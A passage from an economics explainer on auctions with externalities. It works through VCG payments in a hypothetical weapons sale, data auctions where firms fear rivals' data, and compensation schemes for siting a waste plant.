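| C gets it, or the seller keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the countries report only what the weapon is worth to them in use, A wins and pays 6. A gains 4 and the seller receives 6, but B and C together lose 16, so total welfare is −6.

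If each country instead reports its whole column, B wins and total welfare is 6. B pays 2 because, without B, the weapon would have gone to A, and A and C together would have been better off by 10 − 8 = 2. A and C pay nothing. Honest reporting is still each country's best choice, because the proof of truthfulness does not require participants to care only about what they receive themselves.

VCG can also charge countries that receive nothing. If B had no use for the weapon either, the seller would keep it, and B and C would pay 2 each. B would pay 2 because, without its report, A would have won and A and C together would have gained 2. C would pay 2 for the same reason. This resembles the Ukrainian case, in which two threatened parties paid and nobody bought the missiles.

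### Why one number is not enough

In an ordinary second-price auction, how much B should bid depends on who would otherwise win. If A would otherwise win, B gains by winning at any price below 14, because it gets 6 from the weapon and avoids a loss of 8. If C would otherwise win, B gains only at a price below 6.

B has no dominant strategy, because its best bid depends on whether A or C is the stronger rival. Suppose B bids 14, C bids 7 and A bids less than 7. B wins at 7 and loses 1, when it could have let C win and lost nothing. Now suppose B bids 6 and A bids 10. A wins and B loses 8, when B could have won at 10 and lost only 4. A bid between 6 and 14 can be too high against C or too low against A.

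In *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999) show that when bidders are alike in advance and know only their own values and losses, each bids its own value plus the average loss it would suffer if a rival won. B would bid 6 plus half of 8, or 10. A, which would lose nothing if a rival won, would also bid 10, so a coin toss would decide between the best outcome and the worst.

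An ordinary auction can choose an inefficient winner even when every bidder knows everyone's values. In an example from Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2005 survey, three firms value a patent equally, and firms 1 and 2 fear each other most. Suppose the patent is worth 10 to each firm. Firms 1 and 2 would each lose 8 if the other won, but only 2 if firm 3 won. Firm 3 would lose 5 if either of the others won. If firms 1 and 2 each expect the other to win, they bid up to 18, one of them gets the patent, and total welfare is −3. If they both expect firm 3 to win, they bid only up to 12, firm 3 wins at that price, and total welfare is 6. Both outcomes are equilibria. If the firms could bid on who wins, VCG would give the patent to firm 3 and charge it 6.

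Single bids also cannot combine the losses of separate victims. If the weapon were worth only 1 to B, then B would pay at most 9 to stop A, and C at most 8. A would outbid each of them with 10, even though B and C would lose a total of 16 if A won. VCG adds up their reported losses and gives the weapon to B.

### Why staying out does not protect a buyer

In most auctions, a buyer that stays away is no worse off than before. Jehiel and colleagues assume instead that the sale can harm buyers even if they stay away, because they cannot "escape to the moon". If B ignored the weapons sale, VCG would give the weapon to A, because A's gain of 10 exceeds the loss of 8 that C reports. B would then lose 8. If B takes part, it wins the weapon, which it values at 6, and pays 2.

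Under VCG, an honest participant never does worse than it would by staying out. Let *a* be the outcome when *i* takes part and *b* the outcome when it does not. The organiser chose *a* over *b*, so

vᵢ(a) + V₋ᵢ(a) ≥ vᵢ(b) + V₋ᵢ(b)

Without *i*, the others get the most they can, so V₋ᵢ(b) = M₋ᵢ. Subtracting M₋ᵢ from both sides leaves *i*'s payoff on the left and, on the right, vᵢ(b), which is what *i* would get by staying out. The payoff can still be negative. When B has no use for the weapon, it pays 2 and receives nothing, which is better than losing 8.

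Ordinary auctions offer no such guarantee, and a buyer can sometimes gain by leaving. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) gives the example of the battle for Perrier, the mineral water company. The French food group BSN fought the Italian Agnelli group for control, then proposed that its powerful rival Nestlé take over instead. According to The Economist, BSN did this because its chairman feared the Agnellis more.

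As an invented example, suppose Perrier is worth 10 to each company. Agnelli would lose 9 if BSN won, and BSN would lose 7 if Agnelli won. Agnelli will therefore pay up to 19 to beat BSN, and BSN will pay up to 17, so Agnelli wins. Now suppose BSN withdraws. If Agnelli would lose only 1 if Nestlé won, and Nestlé would lose 3 if Agnelli won, Agnelli will pay up to 11 and Nestlé up to 13, so Nestlé wins. If BSN loses 4 when Nestlé wins, it is better off withdrawing, because it would have lost 7 with Agnelli as the owner.

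BSN had to make its withdrawal credible, which it did by selling its Perrier shares to Nestlé. Staying in and bidding zero would not have had the same effect, because Agnelli would still have had to guard against a higher bid. In a formal tender, a company can withdraw credibly by missing the deposit deadline, as long as its rivals know that it has done so.

### How threats raise revenue

The 1996 paper's main results concern a seller that wants to raise as much money as possible. The seller announces that if a buyer refuses to take part, the object will go to whoever that buyer fears most. The buyer will then pay anything up to the loss it would suffer in that case, even if it doesn't get the object.

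Let αⁱ be the largest loss that any rival could cause buyer *i*. When the seller knows everybody's values and losses, Jehiel and colleagues show that the most it can earn is

R = Σᵢ αⁱ + max{0, maxᵢ(πᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ αᵢⱼ)}

In the example, B and C each fear a loss of 8 and A fears nothing, so the first part is 16. The second part is 6, the total welfare from selling to B. The seller can therefore earn 22 by selling the weapon to B for 14 and charging C 8 for not selling it to A.

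| Payoff | VCG | Revenue-maximising sale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −8 |
| Seller | 2 | 22 |
| Total welfare | 6 | 6 |

B gets the weapon either way and total welfare is the same, but the revenue-maximising seller leaves B and C as badly off as if A had won.

The seller may earn more by not selling. If B had no use for the weapon, the seller could keep it and collect 8 each from B and C. Selling to A would bring in only 10, because B and C would pay nothing for a sale they feared. In general, the seller does best to keep the object when any sale would harm the other buyers by more than the object is worth to the winner.

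Keeping the weapon is the right decision here, but the 16 that B and C pay the seller is only a transfer, so a high price for restraint is not necessarily good for welfare. Such payments might even encourage other countries to acquire something dangerous. The model does not consider this because the seller already owns the object.

The seller's threats must also be credible. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to selling to a particular buyer if another refuses to pay, even if it would then rather not. Without that power, the seller would earn less, and they expect the outcome to be further from the best possible. A promise not to sell is easier to make credible, since a country can destroy its weapons, as Ukraine did.

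Resale can also undo a good choice of winner. In a model by Jehiel and Moldovanu, owners cannot commit to keeping the object until a fixed deadline. The same buyer ends up with it whoever owns it first, and that buyer's ownership may not maximise total welfare. The organiser may therefore have to restrict resale as well as choose the right winner.

The countries can't always avoid this by negotiating among themselves. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that such agreements are often unstable even when everyone can talk freely and pay everyone else. Suppose the three countries agree that B should have the weapon. If the seller receives less than 10 in total, it can do better by dealing with A. If it receives more than 6, the buyers are paying more than the weapon is worth to B, and they could all do better by jointly refusing to buy. Every possible payment falls into at least one of these ranges, so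 some group always has a reason to break the agreement.

### When only the buyer knows the harm

As with spectrum, VCG works here only if each bidder knows its own losses. But a country's losses from its neighbour buying a weapon depend on whether the neighbour intends to use it. The neighbour may know this better than the country does, and has little reason to reveal it.

Suppose two types of buyer value a weapon equally, but one would use it and the other would not. If the seller favoured buyers that reported low harm, both types would report low harm. The seller therefore has to treat both types alike, based on the average harm.

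Jehiel and colleagues illustrate the result with two buyers. Each buyer's value for the object and the loss it would cause the other by winning are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two figures are independent, and only the buyer knows them. A revenue-maximising seller sells to the buyer with the higher value if that value is above 0.75, and otherwise keeps the object. The seller also charges each buyer at least 0.375, even one with no chance of winning, and earns about 1.11 on average, which is more than the object could be worth to anyone.

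The seller sometimes sells when it should not and sometimes keeps the object when it should sell. If the higher-value buyer values the object at 0.9 but would cause a loss of 1, the seller sells, which lowers total welfare. If that buyer values it at 0.7 and would cause a loss of only 0.1, the seller keeps it, although a sale would raise total welfare. This is partly because the seller wants revenue, which makes it sell less often. But even a seller that cared only about welfare could not take the loss into account, because it has no way of learning what the loss is.

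### Parties that still cannot bid

Now suppose that a fourth country, D, would lose 9 if B got the weapon but would not mind if A got it. D cannot bid, perhaps because the seller will not deal with it. The other three report their values for every outcome, as before. B wins again and pays 2, but total welfare is now 6 − 9 = −3, so the seller should have kept the weapon.

| Losses the auction counts | Who gets the weapon | Total welfare |
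|---|---|---|
| None | A | −6 |
| B's and C's | B | −3 |
| B's, C's and D's | Nobody | 0 |

If D could take part, the seller would keep the weapon and D would pay 6 to avoid a loss of 9. A cost term of 9 for a sale to B would lead to the same decision without charging D.

Being invited to bid may not be enough to protect a poor country. VCG measures losses by what people would pay to avoid them, so the same danger counts for less when it threatens people with little money. The United States could afford to pay Ukraine hundreds of millions of dollars, but many equally threatened countries could not.

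Letting the threatened parties bid can also make the result worse, as when an established mobile operator bids to keep out a challenger. Suppose the object is a patent, and B and C would lose their 16 by cutting prices to compete with A. Their customers would gain that 16, so total welfare would be 10 if A won and 6 if B won. An auction based only on use values would correctly choose A, but one that took bids on every outcome would give the patent to B.

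Jehiel and Moldovanu found that this kind of blocking can also happen in ordinary auctions. In their model, a modest improvement would help only the least efficient of three firms. One of the other two buys the patent and leaves it unused, which leaves consumers worse off. Each of those two would prefer the other to pay, so one may stay away from the auction. VCG removes this problem by adding their losses together, which makes it easier for them to keep the improvement off the market.

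### Pricing every outcome when firms buy data

With one weapon and three countries, each bidder has only four outcomes to value. If a government sells ten different licences to five firms and may leave any licence unsold, there are about 60 million. Krysta and colleagues propose conditional bids, which can shorten the list of outcomes to value, but only if a bidder's values follow a simple pattern.

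Selling data allows even more outcomes, because the seller can give copies of the same data to several firms. With ten datasets and five firms, there are about a quadrillion possible outcomes. A firm may care about many of them, since it can lose customers when data improves a competitor's predictions.

Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities*, reduce the task to one number for each firm in the market. They assume that firms care about the accuracy of their predictions and not about particular datasets. Let xᵢ be the improvement in firm *i*'s predictions, from 0 with no data to 1 with all of it. Firm *i*'s valuation is

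vᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ηᵢⱼxⱼ

Here vᵢ is what a full improvement would be worth to firm *i*, and ηᵢⱼ is what firm *i* would lose if firm *j* got one. With five firms, each reports five numbers, one for its own gain and four for its losses.

VCG then gives a firm all the data if the firm's own gain is at least as large as the total loss to the others, and otherwise gives it none. The seller can decide on each firm separately because selling the data to one firm doesn't use it up. The seller also doesn't need to know how the data would improve the firms' predictions, as long as more data never makes the predictions worse.

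If A, B and C were firms buying data, with the same values and losses as in the weapons example, the seller would still refuse A and supply B. C paid nothing in the weapons sale because B would have beaten A even without C's report. With data, the seller could supply both A and B, but C's loss, added to B's, would stop the sale to A. C would therefore pay 2, and B would also pay 2 for the same reason.

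Agarwal and colleagues also find that a seller can earn more when firms fear one another, even if it supplies data to fewer of them, because firms will pay to keep data from their competitors. As with weapons, no mechanism can guarantee the best outcome in every case if only the firm that causes a loss knows how large the loss is. As far as the researchers know, existing data marketplaces mostly sell from price lists or by subscription, so there is little practical experience with such auctions.

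The short list of numbers depends on the assumption that a firm loses the same amount from a rival's data no matter what data it has itself. That may often be wrong, since a shop that already knows what customers want might lose little when its competitor learns this too. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) allows a firm's loss to depend on both firms' purchases, which is more realistic but would again require longer bids.

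*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) criticises earlier models of data sharing for assuming that an exchange affects nobody outside it, not even competitors. Agarwal and colleagues include the competing firms, but they measure welfare as the sum of those firms' valuations. This measure gives no weight to the privacy of the people the data describes, or to customers who would have paid less if the seller had supplied A.

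## Siting a waste plant: asking neighbours what it would cost them

People who live beside a proposed waste plant know better than anyone how much the smell, noise and lorries would harm them. If a regulator can work out the damage itself, it can subtract a cost term, as with pollution licences. Otherwise it has to ask the neighbours, who then become participants in the mechanism. They usually expect payment for accepting the plant, whereas the governments threatened by Ukraine's missiles paid to keep them off the market.

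### Three neighbours and a deficit

Suppose a plant is worth 100 to its owner and would cost three neighbours 30, 25 and 20. Their total loss is 75, so the plant would raise total welfare by 25.

Under the usual VCG payments, the organiser approves the plant and charges the owner 75, the loss the owner causes the neighbours. None of the neighbours changed the decision, so they pay nothing. They also receive nothing, so any neighbour with a veto would have blocked the plant.

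The organiser now has exactly enough money to cover the neighbours' losses, but it can't pay them without encouraging them to exaggerate, as Tideman and Tullock warned. The first neighbour could claim up to 55 before the plant stopped being worthwhile. Equal shares of 25 would leave the first neighbour 5 short and would still reward exaggeration, as would any share of the revenue.

The payments that keep the first neighbour honest and willing to take part depend on what the plant is worth to everyone else, which is 100 − 25 − 20 = 55. The organiser should approve the plant if the first neighbour would lose less than 55, and reject it if the loss is greater.

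- Every report that leads to approval must bring the neighbour the same payment. Otherwise the neighbour would choose the report that paid most.
- Every report that leads to rejection must also bring a single payment, and it cannot be negative, because a neighbour with a veto can have no plant for free.
- The first payment must exceed the second by 55. If the gap were only 50, a neighbour with a loss of 52 would block a plant that should go ahead. If it were 60, a neighbour with a loss of 58 would let through a plant that should not.

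The first neighbour must therefore receive at least 55. The same steps give 50 for the second and 45 for the third.

| Neighbour | Loss | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Second | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Third | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 150 | 75 |

The organiser cannot charge the owner more than 75, because at a higher price an owner who valued the plant at 76 might refuse. It pays out 150 and collects 75, so it has a deficit of 75.

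The plant raises total welfare by 25, and each of the four people has to receive the full 25. With *n* neighbours, the deficit is *n* times the gain in total welfare. If 75 neighbours each lost 1, the organiser would have to pay each of them 26, and the deficit would be 1,875.

This assumes that a neighbour's loss could be almost any size. If the organiser knew that the plant was worth 100 and that none of the three neighbours could lose more than 33, it could pay each of them 33 and charge the owner 99 without asking anyone anything.

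### Four aims that conflict

The organiser wants to approve the plant only when it raises total welfare, get honest reports, leave everyone willing to take part, and balance its budget. The payments above achieve the first three goals.

The usual VCG payments belong to a family called Groves schemes, which pay each participant the others' declared welfare plus an amount the participant cannot influence. Baliga and Maskin (2002), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, report Green and Laffont's proof that no Groves scheme balances its budget. In problems like this one, Groves schemes are essentially the only way to make honesty a dominant strategy while always reaching the best outcome.

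Arrow, and separately d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, balanced the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee of honesty. Their scheme pays participants for the effect their reports have on everyone else, averaged over what the others might report. Honesty is then a participant's best choice as long as the others are honest.

Suppose a plant is worth 100 and has two neighbours, each equally likely to lose 90 or nothing. The plant should go ahead unless both would lose 90. If one neighbour reports no loss, the plant will certainly go ahead, which is worth an average of 100 − 45 = 55 to the other two people combined. If that neighbour reports a loss, the plant goes ahead half the time, which is worth an average of 50 to them. The organiser should therefore pay 5 more for a report of no loss.

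It could pay each neighbour 40 for reporting no loss and 35 for reporting a loss, and charge the owner the total. The owner would pay 75 on average, which equals the average gain from the plant. But a neighbour with 90 at stake would lose 45 on average and receive only 35, and so would rather not take part.

No other payments solve this. A neighbour with 90 at stake needs at least 45 on average. A neighbour with nothing at stake could claim to have 90 at stake and collect the same money, so must also expect at least 45. Together they need 90, but the plant brings in only 75. Minehart and Neeman (2002), in *Effective Siting of Waste Treatment Facilities*, note more generally that schemes of this kind balance the budget by sacrificing voluntary participation. The organiser also has to know the probabilities, which VCG does not require.

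### From three neighbours to a whole town

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves that the conflict gets worse as the number of people grows. It assumes that everyone must agree to a project, that only you know what the project is worth to you, and that people's values are independent. Under mild further conditions, the probability that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as more people are involved. *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) had already studied a firm that must compensate the residents around its plant.

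Suppose 1,000 residents would each lose either 1 or nothing, with equal probability, and the plant is worth 600. The total loss will almost certainly be close to 500, so the plant should go ahead. Residents who would lose 1 must be paid 1 before they agree. Those who would lose nothing can also claim a loss of 1, because one claim in a thousand hardly affects the decision. The owner would therefore have to pay about 1,000 for a plant worth 600. Approving the plant only some of the time doesn't help. If it is approved with a probability of one in ten, the payments average about 100 and the plant's value averages 60.

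The assumption that losses are unrelated is doubtful for pollution, because the same fumes reach everybody. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows that the result changes if residents' losses tend to rise and fall together. With many residents, the organiser can then approve the plant whenever it is worthwhile and still balance its budget on average.

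The mechanism compensates people who report a loss only if everyone else reports one too. Suppose a town has 99 residents, each of whom would lose either 1 or nothing, and the share who would lose is equally likely to be anything from none to all. A resident who would lose thinks there is a 2% chance that everyone else would too. For a resident who would lose nothing, the chance is only about 0.02%. A payment of 50, made only if all 99 report a loss, is therefore worth 1 on average to a resident who would lose and about 0.01 to one who would not, who has almost nothing to gain by lying.

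This result is more useful to the theory than to the town. Pesendorfer reasonably rules out schemes that could charge residents large sums, because ordinary people cannot take such risks. But in his own scheme almost everyone who suffers a loss gets no compensation, and they agree to this only because they value a small chance of a large prize at its average. When the budget must balance every time, he shows only that large towns would approve the plant with some positive probability.

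### Coase's case for bargaining

Ronald Coase suggested that the people involved might not need an organiser. If a different decision would produce a larger total benefit, they can agree on a deal that makes them all better off. In the first example, the owner could offer the neighbours 35, 30 and 25. Each neighbour would gain 5 and the owner would keep 10.

That deal is easy to find when everyone knows the losses. The impossibility results show what can go wrong when they don't. Baliga and Maskin also object that, even when nothing is secret, people who refuse to join an agreement to clean up air or sea pollution still benefit from the clean-up.

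In the model, each community can pay 1 to remove a unit of pollution, and everyone benefits from the total removed, *r*. Suppose ten communities are almost alike and each values that total at about 2√*r*.

| Arrangement | Pollution removed | Each member's payoff | Payoff to one that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | 100 | 10 | – |
| Nine agree | 81 | 9 | 18 |

A community that leaves the ten-community agreement raises its payoff from 10 to 18. Communities have the same incentive to leave smaller agreements, so in the end only the community that cares most removes anything, and it removes about one unit. Baliga and Maskin conclude that a government has to compel communities to take part.

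Baliga and Maskin's argument depends on the other nine carrying on without the one that leaves. If the nine could credibly threaten to abandon the whole agreement, the tenth would have good reason to join. Baliga and Maskin think the nine wouldn't carry out such a threat, because doing so would hurt them too.

A neighbour with a veto over a waste plant can block any deal. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) explains how legal rights determine whether residents understate or overstate their losses. If the firm has the right to pollute, residents must pool their money to pay it not to, and each understates their loss in the hope that others will pay. If residents have the right to clean air, each overstates their loss to get more compensation.

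### Dividing the right to pollute

Neeman's solution is to split the right between the firm and the residents. The law might let the firm run its plant at up to half capacity and let any resident block anything above that. Residents might then either pay the firm to do less or be paid to let it do more, so they have a less clear reason to lie in one direction.

The right split can be hard to find. In Neeman's example of a firm and fifteen residents, voluntary bargaining can reach the best outcome if the law lets the firm operate at between 53.1% and 53.8% of capacity. With a modest change in how profits and losses rise with production, no split works. Neeman argues that lawmakers could manage with a few broad classes of case because the range allows for small changes, but a range of less than one percentage point leaves little room for them.

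If no split works, he would let an arbitrator impose the outcome. He measures coercion by how much worse off people are than they would have been under their legal rights. In a simplified model where everyone knows the firm's profit, only the firm needs to be coerced, and the coercion required shrinks very quickly as the town grows.

This apparent escape from Mailath and Postlewaite's result depends largely on what lawmakers already know and how they assign the right. They know how losses vary from person to person, so in a large town they can predict the total almost exactly. In Neeman's simplified case, they give nearly the whole right to whichever side the best decision would favour. If they misjudged the typical loss, the arbitrator would have to coerce people much more.

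### Firms that report on one another

An organiser can also learn about people from others who know them. Duggan and Roberts, in *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution*, apply this idea to regulating firms that know more about one another than the regulator does.

1. The regulator arranges the firms in a circle. Each firm buys a quantity of pollution for itself and says how much the next firm will buy.
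2. The regulator works out each firm's price per unit from the marginal damage. In this calculation it replaces the firm's own quantity with the figure that the previous firm gave for it.
3. Each firm pays this price for the pollution it buys, plus a penalty if it was wrong about the next firm.

No firm can affect its own price, so each buys pollution until another unit is worth no more than the price. The penalty gives each firm a reason to predict correctly how much the next firm will buy, and when the predictions are correct, the price equals the true marginal damage.

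In the earlier pollution example with two identical firms, the best level is 25 units each at a price of 50. Suppose firm 2 says that firm 1 will buy only 10. Firm 1's price falls to 35, because marginal damage equals total pollution and the regulator adds firm 2's 25 units to the predicted 10. Firm 1 then buys 32.5 units, and firm 2 pays a penalty because its prediction was wrong by 22.5. Firm 2 does best by predicting accurately, and the only equilibrium has the best level of pollution. Dasgupta and colleagues' tax can also have bad equilibria. With three or more firms, Duggan and Roberts can also share out the payments so that the budget balances.

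The drawback is that a firm's best choice now depends on what the others do, and the firms must know one another's costs and profits. Duggan and Roberts (1999), a working paper, adds a version for firms with less complete knowledge. Firms could also collude by agreeing to report low figures for one another. Duggan and Roberts address this by having two firms report on each one, which stops any pair from gaining together, but they do not analyse larger groups.

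Making the scheme voluntary brings back the deficit. Duggan and Roberts would let each firm continue polluting at its existing level for free, charging it only for increases and paying it for cuts. If both firms in the example emitted 50 units before regulation, each would cut 25 units, and the regulator would owe them 2,500 in total.

The scheme does not solve the problem of siting a waste plant, because the regulator must already know how much pollution harms the public and see what each firm emits. Neighbours might be able to judge one another's losses, since they live with the same smells, but friends on the same street could easily agree to vouch for one another's claims.

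### Auctions for a host town

Governments often know they want to build a waste plant and need only decide where. Many towns may agree that the region needs the plant while each refuses to host it. American states have tried both overriding local opposition and offering compensation, with limited success. Minehart and Neeman report that developers tried six times to site hazardous waste facilities in Massachusetts between 1981 and 1990, under new incentive-based laws, and failed each time. One company wrote off $16 million after failing to find a site for a $42 million incinerator.

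Economists have proposed auctions in which the town that would mind a waste plant least becomes its host. Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and colleagues (1987), in *A compensation mechanism for siting noxious facilities*, studied sealed bidding by towns that each guard against their worst possible result. In a related design by Kunreuther and Kleindorfer, the host receives its own bid and the other towns pay theirs. These payments add up to more than the host needs, and the organiser can't return the surplus without distorting the bids.

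Inhaber (1991), in *Can an Economic Approach Solve the High-Level Nuclear Waste Problem*, proposed a "reverse Dutch auction", in which the government offers a payment to any county that will take the waste and raises it until one accepts. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2003), he argues that the rising offer would lead people to urge their politicians to accept before another county took the money. The government pays, so there is no budget for the counties to balance. But a county that would accept 40 has a reason to hold out for more if it thinks its nearest rival wants 60.

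In Minehart and Neeman's auction, the towns' payments and receipts balance exactly. Every town bids the loss it would suffer as host, and the lowest bidder gets the plant. (If building costs differ between sites, the organiser adds them to the bids.) Each town is assigned a share of the second-lowest bid in proportion to the waste it produces, and the other towns pay their shares to the host.

| Town | Share of waste | Loss as host | Payment | Result |
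|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40 | Receives 48 | +8 |
| B | 30% | 60 | Pays 18 | −18 |
| C | 50% | 90 | Pays 30 | −30 |

Towns B and C are willing to pay because a town that stays out must treat its own waste. Minehart and Neeman assume that treating a fraction of the waste costs a town at least that fraction of the cost of treating all of it. B would therefore lose at least 30% of 60, or 18, by staying out, and C at least 45. In the first example, the neighbours' alternative was to have no plant at all, so they were much more expensive to satisfy.

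The auction gives up strict truthfulness. If B guessed that A would bid 40, it could bid 41 and cut its payment from 18 to 12.3. But if A actually bid 45, B would have to host the plant for 31.5 and lose 28.5 overall, instead of the 18 it would have paid after an honest bid. Minehart and Neeman argue that this risk keeps bids close to the truth, and prove that a town has little to gain from a low bid when there are many towns. A low bid is more tempting when there are only a few towns and they know one another well.

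When two towns bid, the organiser can pay the host either its own lower bid or the other town's higher one. *Low-bid Auction Versus High-bid Auction For Siting Noxious Facilities* corrects an approximation in earlier work by O'Sullivan and finds the high-bid version much better. There is less experimental evidence than theory. Waehrer (1997), in *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private*, notes that a step-by-step procedure by Richardson and Kunreuther performed well in experiments, but that they did not work out how bidders should behave in equilibrium. Governments have seldom used siting auctions, so nobody knows how well they would withstand a local election.

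### The towns next door

In most of these auctions, a town reports only what a plant within its own borders would cost it. Waehrer cites Ingberman's criticism that a host can shift much of the harm onto other people by putting the plant near its boundary. Towns downwind, downstream or on the lorry route may also suffer. Hamilton and Eynan (2023) study how such spillovers affect siting decisions, including for wind farms and large solar arrays.

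Suppose a fourth town, D, lies downwind of A and would lose 30 if A hosted the plant, but nothing if B or C did. The auction still chooses A, whose bid of 40 is the lowest. The total loss is 70 with A as host and 60 with B, so B would be the better choice.

Waehrer's remedy is to have every town report what each possible site would cost it, much as the countries in the weapons sale reported a value for every buyer. He shows that, under reasonable assumptions, a mechanism can then choose the best site, balance its budget and keep towns willing to take part. Each town does best by reporting honestly if the others do. The result assumes that one town's losses reveal nothing about another's. The rules specify where the plant goes if a town stays out, so a town cannot always protect itself by refusing.

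Some towns would find the payments hard to accept, because a town can receive less compensation when its losses rise. Under the ordinary VCG payments, D pays nothing if it would lose nothing from a plant in A. If it would lose 30, its report moves the plant to B, which raises the other towns' losses from 40 to 60. D then pays the increase of 20, as the resident in Nisan's bridge example paid for stopping the bridge.

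### How compensation changes people's behaviour

If the organiser paid claims in full and all three neighbours raised theirs to the limit, the claims would total 55 + 50 + 45 = 150, and the organiser would reject a plant that was worth building.

The truthful payments remove this temptation for one person acting alone, but create others. If the first neighbour's loss of 30 fell equally on two people in the same house, they could register separately and receive 40 each, or 80 instead of 55. Neighbours could also agree to understate their losses, because a lower claim by one raises the payments to the others. Suppose the plant were worth only 60, so it should not go ahead. If all three neighbours reported no loss, the organiser would approve the plant, charge the owner nothing and pay each neighbour 60. The neighbours would be better off, but the public would pay 180 for a plant that reduced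 total welfare by 15.

Compensation can also encourage people to move near the plant. If everyone living there received 30 and a newcomer would lose 20 from the plant, the newcomer would gain 10 by moving in but add 20 to the total loss. Minehart and Neeman leave this effect out of their model. They cite O'Sullivan's view that it is unlikely to matter when one large plant saves far more than the local harm and the loss from this distortion. Waehrer mentions a proposal by Sullivan to choose the site by lottery, which would reduce the distortion. A simpler safeguard is to pay only those who lived there before the plan was announced, and to let them keep the money if they leave.

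### People who cannot report

A siting auction usually takes one bid from each town, so someone has to bid on the residents' behalf. Suppose the council of a town with 1,000 residents can accept a plant in return for a payment of 1,000, shared equally. Each of the 100 residents living nearest the plant would lose 20, and the other 900 would lose nothing. Those 900 would each gain 1 and may vote for the deal, even though the total loss is twice the payment. Inhaber's rising offer would add to the pressure on the 100 who live nearest.

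Minehart and Neeman cite evidence that developers seek out places where they expect little opposition. This leads to a good choice if people there mind the plant less, but not if they mind just as much and lack the time, money or contacts to organise.

Children and future residents cannot report their costs, even though some waste stays dangerous for longer than any council will last. A trustee could report for them, but the trustee's figure would be another estimate of the outside cost, and the VCG payments give nobody a reason to get that estimate right.

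As with pollution licences, a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose the plant is worth 100, and would cause losses of 75 in total to its three neighbours and 40 to a child not yet born. If the organiser heard only the neighbours' honest reports, it would approve the plant, and total welfare would fall by 15. The trustee could prevent this by reporting any loss above 25 for the child.
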